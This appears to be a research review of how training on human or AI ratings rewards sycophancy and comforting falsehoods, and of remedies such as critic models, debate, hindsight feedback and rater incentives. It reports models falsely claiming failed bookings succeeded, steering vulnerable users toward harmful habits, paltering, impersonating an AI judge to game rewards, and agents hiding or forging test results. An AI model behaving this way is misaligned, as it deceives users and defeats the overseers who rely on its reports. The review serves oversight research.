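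For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

An invented example shows how this could happen even if the main signal stayed the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, while the clicks score it 0.4 above. If the clicks have 10% of the total weight, the flattering answer trails by 0.23. If they have 50%, it leads by 0.05 and training favours it. The flattering answer takes the lead once the clicks have more than about 43% of the weight. OpenAI did not give the real weights.

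OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Most automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. That response included thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences, so the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a model that had learned to win undeserved approval would have passed.

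The episode is good evidence that users' approval can conflict with what a developer wants, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Separating the effect of the clicks would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without them.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". Such replies may well have included comforting falsehoods, but OpenAI published no count of false statements. Also, encouraging someone's anger or doubts is a way of agreeing with them that doesn't comfort them much.

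### False bookings for simulated users

Carroll had earlier helped lead an experiment that used such feedback as its only reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model over several rounds. Language models played the users and rated each reply, and the training method learned from separate good and bad ratings instead of comparisons between replies.

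In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the assistant's booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Other times, it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

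Falsely reporting a booking is very similar to falsely reporting that all tests pass. The starting model had gone through safety training and almost never behaved badly in this task, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, so starting with an honest model gave little protection against this reward.

Another task involved users who wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to identify and encourage those users while advising everyone else normally. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. Standard sycophancy tests also often failed to reveal it, and some of the manipulative models scored no worse than before training.

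The assistant could probably recognise vulnerable users more easily than it would in practice, because it could read background details that implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The researchers had asked a language model to write these details. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, though they think it plausible for some minorities of users.

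The booking result depends less on unusual users, because nobody booking through the assistant can see the tool's output. However, the experiment covers only feedback given during the conversation, a limitation that hindsight feedback is meant to address. A real traveller would soon notice that no ticket had arrived, and might then leave a bad rating or stop using the assistant.

### Good news about unknown products

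Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured claims in both directions, so their results can distinguish a drift towards good news from a general loss of accuracy. As in *RLHS*, an assistant helped a shopper who wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. In 1,200 scenarios the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, in 1,200 it knew that the product lacked the feature, and in 1,200 it had no information either way. The table shows how often each model claimed that the product had the feature.

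| What the assistant knew | Llama 3 before training | After | Llama 2 before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Training multiplied Llama 3's odds of making an unfounded positive claim by about 21 when the assistant had no information, and by about 16 when it had information that the product lacked the feature. Under the ideal formula for RLHF, a score lead of about 0.3 at β = 10 would be enough to cause changes this large.

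When Llama 3 had no information about whether a product had the feature a shopper wanted, training reduced its claims that the feature was missing from 16.8% to 5.8%. If training had only taught the models to sound sure, these claims should have become more common. The trained model did give definite answers more often, but they were nearly always the answer the shopper hoped for.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the models had become confused about the facts. They asked each model a multiple-choice question and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then defined a "Bullshit Index":

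index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

An index near 0 means a model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means its claims hardly depend on its beliefs. A model that always stated the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that training weakened the models' commitment to reporting the truth more than their ability to track it, though a multiple-choice probability is only an indirect measure of what a model believes.

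Some of the misleading answers contained nothing false. They relied on "paltering," the paper's term for using true statements to create a false impression, such as advertising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks. Before training, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the value of the shopper's decision, on a scale from −1 to 1. After training, the loss was 0.89, larger than the loss associated with unsupported claims. A rater who checked each statement separately could miss paltering. People asked to label paltering and similar tactics agreed very little with one another, so the measurements are rough.

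No person's ratings went into the training, which is the main weakness of this evidence. Liang and colleagues had already trained these models for *RLHS*, using a larger Llama model to play the shopper and compare two conversations. The simulated shopper's satisfaction rose during training, but for Llama 2 the average value of its decisions eventually fell below zero, meaning it would have been better off buying nothing. A real shopper might be more suspicious, particularly after having to return a television.

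The change was also much smaller outside the marketplace task the assistant was trained on. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the four misleading tactics that Liang and colleagues tracked rose by 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the marketplace.

### Comfort, persuasion and agreement

The marketplace experiment gives the strongest evidence that training can reward a falsehood for describing a good outcome. Pleasant false claims became much more common, while unpleasant ones became less common. The booking experiment also supports this conclusion, since the assistant lost approval if it admitted the error and avoided that loss if it claimed success. However, the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would falsely report a failure after a successful booking.

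Wen and colleagues' results concern persuasion. Neither answer to a reading question would have comforted the evaluators, who earned more if they judged correctly. The Claude 2 results concern agreement, including harsher feedback on arguments the user disliked. The GPT-4o update combined agreement with flattery, and OpenAI's account does not let us identify any comforting falsehoods separately.

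The experiments that clearly produced comforting falsehoods used language models as raters, while the studies with real people measured something else. Even the marketplace result can be explained without assuming that raters prefer good news, because the hidden-outcome account also predicts it. To test whether raters have that preference, researchers would have to train a model on the choices of people who knew that the pleasant claim was false, and no one did this in these experiments.

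## Giving raters evidence, critics and knowledge of the outcome

If raters reward false reports because they cannot see what happened, a developer can either show them more or correct the ratings for what they missed. Showing them more raises the share who notice a false report. In the earlier model, with a comfort premium of 0.4, the false "all tests pass" stops winning once that share reaches about 23%, so even an imperfect aid can reverse the direction of training.

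### More time, source documents and logs

The simplest way to help raters is to give them more time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from the pool used to train ChatGPT to review short pieces of code in which other contractors had planted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent about 50 minutes on each example, compared with less than three minutes for Hosking's crowdworkers. AI models still caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. The reviewers wrote short reviews, did not know some of the software libraries, and faced some bugs that were hard to spot.

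Raters can check some claims more easily than others by running code. One command would show that two tests fail, but a program that passes every test can still have a security hole, and a reviewer who doesn't know where to look can spend an hour without finding it.

For factual claims, the equivalent aid is a source document. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had paid raters judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI system had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this work, and focused on the 280 sentences the system was least confident about.

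Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time on these sentences. Those who saw the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and they did no worse than unaided raters when the system's own verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters when the verdict was right (86% compared with 71.3%) but significantly worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

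Dividing the work gave a larger gain. When the system decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of raters given quotations decided the rest, accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the system alone. After more practice, however, raters did just as well without the quotations, and seeing the full analysis with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate.

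To check whether an agent fixed a program, the rater needs a log that the agent cannot edit. In the installation example from Lang and colleagues, a complete record of the agent's commands would show that it had discarded error messages. If the log showed no errors, the rater could then tell whether the agent had stopped or had hidden a failure. But the log has to be complete, and the rater has to find the relevant line among what may be thousands. Even an accurate log can mislead if the test command skipped the tests that would have failed.

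### AI critics and their false alarms

A critic is a model that reads an answer and points out possible errors to the rater. To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert a subtle bug into AI-written code and describe the bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code, and the researchers trained the critic on these rankings, the same way an assistant is trained. Because the contractors knew about the bug, they could check whether a critique found it and didn't have to rely on how convincing the critique sounded.

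Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers again without a critique, the rating fell that much in 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Still, the result suggests that the original raters missed many errors they would have caught if they had been shown where to look.

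Critic models also report nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people do. Reviewers working with CriticGPT reported fewer of both than the model alone, but more than unaided reviewers. Critics that listed more problems caught more real ones but also raised more false alarms.

The harm from a critic's false alarms depends on how common false reports are. Suppose that 20 of every 100 success reports are false, and that a critic objects to 80% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones. It would then object to 16 false reports and 16 true ones, so a rater who marked down every report it objected to would penalize as many true reports as false ones.

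The rater therefore has to check the objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this with AI judges, using programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic cut the judge's approval of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked far less when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it knows more than the judge and the judge verifies the critic's objections. With five pairings this is still a hypothesis, though the raters who trusted the Gemini fact-checker's verdicts too much seem to have made the same mistake as the judges that checked less.

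McAleese and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the improved ratings, so they couldn't show that doing so would make it more honest. They also warn that a critic may add consistent biases of its own. A critic that sees only the final report also can't check whether the tests passed.

### Two models arguing before a judge

In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The method is meant to make a lie harder to defend than the truth, because a capable opponent can point out its flaws. Suppose one model argues that all tests pass and the other quotes a line of the log that records a failure. The first model must then explain that line in a way that fits the rest of the log, and its honest opponent needs to point out only one contradiction that the judge can understand.

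This argument assumes that the judge can trust the quotation. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) designed their experiment to ensure this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read, and a program marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who saw only the question and the answers.

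Debate is usually compared with a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time while the judge asks questions. Three other studies with human judges made the same comparison. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, from 2023, also used stories that judges could not read, and had either people or AI models argue. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, and many of them began with a false belief about the topic.

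| Study | Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI models | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI models | 70.1% (63.2% before) | 60.0% (61.4% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | AI models | 57.6% (41.3% before) | 48.8% (51.3% before) |

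Debate beat the single adviser by about ten points in four of the five rows. The exception involved early AI debaters that quoted much less useful evidence than people did. The 16-point rise in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would give 50%. The single adviser also argued for the wrong answer half the time, which real assistants don't do, so it was probably easier to beat than an ordinary assistant would be.

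In the COVID-19 study, judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when a single adviser argued against it. Khan and colleagues also selected for more persuasive arguments, and found that this made AI judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser but more accurate when they heard a debate. If this holds for people, optimising AI outputs for persuasiveness would make raters more accurate in debates but less accurate in ordinary conversations.

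Debate doesn't always help. Jain and colleagues gave one group of raters a single-turn debate, made up of two opposing analyses of the same sentence. These raters did no better than unaided ones. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but gave no comparable gain in most settings with AI judges. When groups of similar judges discussed a debate, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

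None of these experiments compared welcome with unwelcome falsehoods. Judges had to choose the true answer and were never asked which one they would rather hear. Debate will also fail where neither side can produce evidence. If two models give opposite answers about whether the tests pass and there is no log, the judge can only pick the more plausible answer.

### Training a model through debate

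A judge who decides well at first may do worse once training has taught the models the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind using reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward (RLAIF). They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model as the judge. The judge did not see the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

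In the ordinary version, the model's reward was the share of eight judgements that favoured it. The model learned to exploit the judge, for instance by adding comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded according to the share of judgements that went against the answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two, although the gap was less than five points. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

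The critic also gamed the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even then, the critic learned to object to nearly everything, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations, and letting the first model reply reduced the harm. Elasky and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from replies, but they did not train their models.

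An opponent rewarded for finding fault can counter false good news. It would attack true good news just as readily, so the method depends on the judge being able to tell the two apart. In mathematics, all the information the judge needs is on the page. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to distinguish from sound reasoning in subjective tasks, where they have not yet tested the method.

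### Rating after the outcome

Critics and debates help raters to judge a claim before they know how things turned out. Hindsight feedback waits until they know. Liang and colleagues developed it for advice, where the benefit depends on what the user does next. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation, which in simplified form are:

Foresight value = Σ (rater's belief in each outcome after the conversation) × (value of that outcome)

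Hindsight value = Σ (simulator's probability of each outcome, given what the user did) × (value of that outcome)

The assistant can raise the foresight value just by saying things that change the rater's beliefs, but what it says cannot change the simulator's probabilities if the simulator never sees the conversation.

In the television example, suppose the customer becomes 80% sure of the false claim that one set has 8K resolution. If a suitable set is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the customer expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from buying it, compared with 0 after the honest answer. Once the customer has bought the set and learned that it isn't 8K, the lie is worth −1, one point less than the honest answer.

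Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences of a purchase, because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people suffer real losses would be unethical. A customer, real or simulated, talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the item meets the customer's requirement, and the customer rates the service after learning the outcome. The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF.

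An inaccurate simulator doesn't always reward lying. Suppose it gives the televisions a 30% chance of having 8K. The average reward for a purchase is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, however persuasive the assistant is, so the honest answer still scores higher. But if the simulator puts the chance at 60%, the average reward is 0.2, and the assistant gains from any lie that leads to a purchase. Keeping the simulator separate from the conversation prevents the assistant from influencing its estimates, but the assistant can still mislead customers into buying whatever the simulator overrates.

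### What partial hindsight misses

Liang and colleagues compare two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, customers learn about the item they bought. With full or "oracle" hindsight, they also learn what they would have got from the items they turned down. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, since people seldom find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, and the listing for a third did not specify. An assistant trained with partial hindsight said only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. The purchase scored 0.81 instead of 1 on the paper's scale, which divides the lowest suitable price by the price paid, but the customer could not tell from the outcome that a cheaper model also qualified.

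Partial hindsight has the same blind spot for false discouragement. In the experiment with real people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have found out if the assistant had wrongly told them nothing was suitable. Partial hindsight is therefore better at exposing false comfort that leads to a purchase than false discouragement that prevents one. A developer who relied on it might end up with an assistant that is too cautious.

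### Simulated and real shoppers

The main experiment used the simulated shopper described earlier. For the hindsight versions, a language model predicted the outcome of each purchase. The table gives results for Llama 2, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, large model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
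| Partial hindsight, assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Partial hindsight made the advice worth having, even when the simulator was no more capable than the assistant. Hindsight training also improved honesty outside the shopping task. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama 3's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training, compared with 0.43 after ordinary training.

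The researchers then recruited 200 people, each of whom talked to one of two trained versions of Llama 3 in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the item or return it.

| Measure | Trained on ratings before the outcome | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
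| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. After people learned the outcome, the gap was more than a point. This is some of the best evidence that people mark down comforting falsehoods once they find out, as the hidden-outcome account predicts. It doesn't show how much they minded the lie itself, because they had also just learned that they had bought the wrong thing.

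The participants were paid $1.10 to play a role and lost no money on a bad purchase. More importantly, the study used their ratings to test the assistants, not to train them. To check whether the simulated customer was a fair substitute, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulation in all ten. With so few scenarios, that result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%.

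### Modelling what the rater cannot see

A developer who can't show raters the outcome might still correct for their ignorance. Lang and colleagues propose fitting the reward model on the assumption that a rating reflects the rater's average over everything that might have happened, and then inferring from the ratings what the rater values.

In the installation example, a rater who thinks a quiet log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure worth −5 scores it at −2, even if the agent honestly stopped after installing the driver. A developer who knows the rater's suspicion and the value of a hidden failure can solve −2 = 0.5x + 0.5 × (−5) to recover the true value of stopping, x = 1. The developer needs an accurate estimate of the suspicion, because assuming 40% gives x = 0 and assuming 60% gives x = 2.5.

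Even knowing exactly what the rater believes may not be enough to infer the correct reward. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. The ratings then depend only on the average value of the two cases, say 11. Both cases could have a value of 11, or the value could be 21 with suppression and 1 without. Training the agent on a reward model with the second pair of values would lead it to suppress error messages, and more ratings of the same kind could not correct the reward model.

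Lang and colleagues state exactly when this problem arises. Let B be the table of the rater's beliefs, and let Γ be the operation that adds up the rewards for single states into the total value of a sequence of events. Ratings determine the true totals, up to a constant, if and only if:

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here ker B contains every change to the totals that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs and so leaves the ratings the same. The image im Γ contains every set of totals that rewards for single states could produce. The developer cannot detect a change that belongs to both. In the NumPy example, no change that leaves the ratings the same can come from rewards for single states, so the ratings determine the true values.

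The researchers tried the correction on four cases in which ordinary RLHF picks the wrong policy. It fixed both NumPy cases and one of the two CUDA cases. They attributed the CUDA success to luck, because in theory the ratings there do not determine the answer. They also constructed a case in which some of the reward functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than making no correction.

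When the ratings determine the true values, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the result. But they know of no easy way to specify a real person's beliefs about a complicated log, which also differ between raters. They suggest modelling beliefs about a few important features, as Lang and Forré later did, or combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from raters who saw everything.

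The correction also assumes that ratings reflect only the rater's values and beliefs. If a rater gives reports extra points just for being cheerful, the method will treat cheerfulness as something the rater wants, and training will make the model's reports more cheerful.

### Slow, irreversible and self-reported outcomes

Retirement advice may take decades to prove right or wrong. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by stopping early. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before and rewards in a single step vary by at most R, events after step N can change the difference between two scores by at most γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5 and R = 1, the limit falls below the comfort premium of 0.4 after two steps. With γ = 0.9, it takes about 30 steps, or 30 years if each step is a year. This is the worst case, but it shows why a follow-up survey after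 a month would do little to help raters judge a pension plan.

Simulation can shorten the wait, and when the outcome depends on chance, it can show failures that a user's own experience would probably miss. If a plan fails one time in five, most users will never see it fail, but ten simulated trials will include at least one failure about 89% of the time. However, a model that learned from optimistic accounts of such plans may underestimate how often they fail. Replaying recorded events gives better grounded results. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents make commitments as real events unfold again day by day, then learn how those commitments turned out. But a replay can't answer questions that the historical record doesn't, such as what would have happened to a patient who had chosen a different treatment.

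Hindsight ratings from real users are least reliable when the harm cannot be undone. Someone who was wrongly told that a mole was harmless may be too ill to rate the advice a year later, or may have stopped using the assistant. The ratings would then come mostly from people who were correctly reassured. A simulation avoids this dropout problem, but no experiment can safely test the simulation's predictions on patients. For irreversible decisions, it makes more sense to have a critic or an opposing debater challenge the advice before the user acts on it.

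All of these methods fail if the AI is the only source of information about the outcome. If an AI portfolio manager forges its own account statements, a customer who waits a year before rating it will still be relying on forged statements. A critic or debater who reads the same statements is no better informed. Lang and colleagues' correction doesn't cover this case either, because their theory leaves out forged messages.

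The customer needs a statement sent directly by the bank, and similarly a user who asked for a repair needs test results from a machine the agent can't write to. Checking only some of the reports may not be enough. In the installation example, forging a success message increases the agent's expected reward if raters believe more than about 6% of such messages, so independent checks would have to expose about 94% of the forgeries. If the developer raises the penalty for deception from 1 to 15 by subtracting it directly from the reward, exposing just over half is enough.

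## Changing the question, the raters and the scoring

Giving raters better evidence helps only if they choose the truth once they can recognize it. If they also reward good news for its own sake, a developer has to change the question, the raters or the way it turns ratings into rewards. These changes cost money and can backfire, so it makes sense to first measure how much comfort and truth each affect ratings.

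### An audit that crosses truth with comfort

Take pairs of coding tasks that differ only in the outcome. In one, the repair worked, and in the other, two tests still fail. For both tasks, raters compare the same two reports, "All tests pass" and "Two tests fail", matched for length and tone. The pleasant report is true for the first task and false for the second. Suppose a report gains c points for good news and v points for being true. The pleasant report then leads by:

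c + v when it is true

c − v when it is false

The average of the two leads is c, and half the difference between them is v. Suppose the pleasant report wins 222 of 400 comparisons when it is false. That is 55.5%, a lead of 0.22. What this means depends on how often the same report wins when it is true:

| Wins for the pleasant report when true | Comfort premium c | Weight on truth v |
|---|---|---|
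| 222 of 400 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 290 of 400 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 340 of 400 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

In the first row, truth makes no difference to raters' choices, perhaps because they can't see which report is true. Showing them the test results might fix this. In the last row, they respond strongly to truth but even more strongly to good news. A developer who tested only pleasant falsehoods would get 55.5% in both cases and could not tell them apart.

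Some of the measured premium may reflect a reasonable belief that repairs usually work. The developer should therefore repeat the audit with raters who have seen the test results. Any premium that remains must come from liking good news, and v becomes k, the earlier model's penalty for a noticed lie. This assumes that raters mind false hope and false alarms equally. If they mind false hope more, the audit will underestimate the premium.

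With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error around an even split is 2.5 percentage points, so a 55.5% win rate for the pleasant falsehood is about 2.2 standard errors above chance. If its wins fall to 153, or 38%, after a change of protocol, the drop is about five times the standard error of the difference. The earlier model predicts a drop of this size when the share of raters who notice the falsehood rises from 10% to 50%.

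But comparisons by the same rater are not independent. If 40 raters make ten comparisons each, and each rater's choices have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the standard error grows to 3.4 points. The original 55.5% is then only 1.6 standard errors above chance. Recruiting many raters and giving each a few pairs is better.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* offers a method for matching the reports. A language model rewrites an answer to add a feature, such as flattery, then rewrites the result to remove it. Because both versions have been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting are less likely to favour one of them. The flattering versions in that study differed in tone, whereas an audit of comfort would have to keep the tone fixed and change the fact. The crossed audit is still a proposal.

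### Asking about truth before preference

A single overall preference combines accuracy with everything else the rater liked. The developer could instead ask the rater first whether each answer is true, false or impossible to judge, and then which one they prefer. An answer the rater marks as false cannot win. If the rater marks both as false, the developer can leave the pair out of the preference data.

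Hosking's study gives some support for this order, since crowdworkers' overall scores followed factual errors more closely after they had looked for errors. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) adds indirect support. Americans judged the accuracy of 16 political headlines, half of them true. Each participant's score was the number of true headlines they called true minus the number of false headlines they called true. The average was 3.01 among people paid for accuracy, 2.42 among people also paid to identify, before judging accuracy, which headlines their political allies would like, and 2.02 among unpaid participants.

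Thinking about what others would like therefore seems to interfere with judging what is true. InstructGPT's instruction that raters consider which output they would rather receive might have a similar effect. But Rathje and colleagues did not test the questions in the opposite order, and participants who answered both also had two payments to think about.

Asking about truth does not help raters who miss the falsehood. Excluding every answer that raters mark as false works like the infinite penalty in the earlier model, where the falsehood still won 54% of comparisons when one rater in ten noticed it. Much therefore depends on how many of the others answer "cannot tell" when given that option. If half of them do, and the developer sends their pairs to experts who catch the falsehood 80% of the time, its share drops to 32%. If only one in ten of them does, it drops only to 50%.

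### Planted items and paying for accuracy

Raters who earn a fixed amount per task have little reason to admit uncertainty or spend time checking. A company could find out who is careful by having experts recheck some of each rater's choices. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that on three of four preference datasets, separating careful from careless raters required 100 to 500 checks per rater, even on optimistic assumptions, because so many pairs were close calls.

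Liu and colleagues suggest showing raters some pairs twice. In their model, a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and otherwise flips a coin. If careful choices never change, the rater repeats a choice with probability:

1/2 + η/2

If raters see the same pairs twice, one who judges 95% of them carefully and guesses on the rest will repeat 97.5% of choices, and one who judges 80% carefully will repeat 90%. Repeating pairs can therefore detect carelessness but not a shared bias, because someone who always picks the cheerful answer repeats every choice. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, but this does not show which set of ratings was closer to the truth.

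A developer can test for the bias directly by planting items with known answers. For example, it can run a program's tests, write a false report of success and count how many raters catch it. With 100 such reports spread across the pool of raters, the estimated detection rate would be within about ten percentage points of the true rate. The developer would have to keep updating the planted reports, because Wen's experiment suggests that training can make a model's errors harder to catch.

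The same items can support a bonus. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule for workers who may skip questions. The developer sets a confidence threshold T, and only the planted questions count. If the minimum bonus is zero, the rule simplifies to:

bonus = maximum × T^(number of questions skipped), or zero if any answer is wrong

Skipping a question multiplies the bonus by T. Answering with confidence p keeps the bonus with probability p and otherwise loses all of it. Answering therefore gives a higher expected bonus than skipping only when p is above T. If T is 75%, each skip costs a quarter of the remaining bonus.

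In tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk with more than 900 worker-task pairs, data quality often at least doubled at the same or lower total cost. The questions had definite answers, such as whether a photograph showed the Golden Gate Bridge, so the rule suits questions about truth but not preference.

A developer who wants probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can use a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn most by stating what they really believe. One example is the Brier rule:

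score = 1 − (q − x)²

Here q is the stated probability that a report is true, and x is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a rater believes that "all tests pass" is 70% likely to be true and receives $1 times the score. On average, stating 70% earns 0.7 × $0.91 + 0.3 × $0.51 = $0.79, stating 90% earns $0.75, and stating 100% earns $0.70.

Exaggerating from 70% to 90% costs only four cents, so the rule does little to deter a rater who strongly wants to be kind. It does more to encourage checking, because a rater who runs the tests can earn the full dollar, 21 cents more than from an honest guess. At $15 an hour, that pays for 50 seconds of work. But if the developer knows the answer to only one report in ten, the average gain falls to two cents, or about five seconds of work, so the bonuses on these planted items would have to be much larger.

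### What payment can and cannot fix

Rathje and colleagues offered people up to $1 for correctly judging whether headlines were true. Participants believed headlines that suited their party more often than headlines that didn't, and in the first experiment payment shrank this gap by 31%. This was mainly because they accepted more unwelcome true headlines, which they called true 52% of the time when paid and 38% when unpaid. Payment did not significantly reduce belief in welcome false headlines. If AI raters responded the same way, paying them would make them more likely to accept unpleasant truths, but it wouldn't help them reject comforting falsehoods.

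The bias was even harder to reduce when the claims were unfamiliar. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, wrote 20 short messages based on little-known social science findings and reversed the finding in half of them. Participants judged the messages for either a flat fee or a fee plus payments for accuracy. In the first study, each correct judgement earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, and these incentives reduced the partisan gap by about a third. In the second study, the stakes were $1.50 per judgement, but the gap shrank by only 22%.

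In a third study, participants could avoid any risk by calling a message false, which neither earned nor cost them money. In one version, correctly calling a message true earned $0.50 and wrongly doing so cost $1.50, so it made sense to say "true" only with more than 75% confidence. More than half of the bias remained. Many participants evidently believed their wrong answers, and a "cannot tell" option would not help people in that position.

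Partisan loyalty differs from a wish for comfort, and Thaler found no bias towards good news among participants who were paid for accuracy. Still, these experiments show that payment can discourage raters from rewarding an answer they know to be false. A rater who sincerely believes the false report needs to see the test log.

### Paying raters when nobody knows the answer

Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, without using a known answer. Rewarding simple agreement is risky, because raters can earn money by guessing what everyone else will say. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) proposes a rule for comparisons that compares a rater's choice with the choices of two others:

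payment = 2 × (1 if the choice matches the first person's) − 2 × (1 if it matches the second person's)

The developer chooses the two so that an honest rater is more likely to match the first. If the matching rates are 70% and 50%, honest answers earn 0.4 on average. Coin flips match both equally often, so they earn nothing on average. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, honest reporting earns raters at least as much as any other equilibrium in which they all follow the same strategy.

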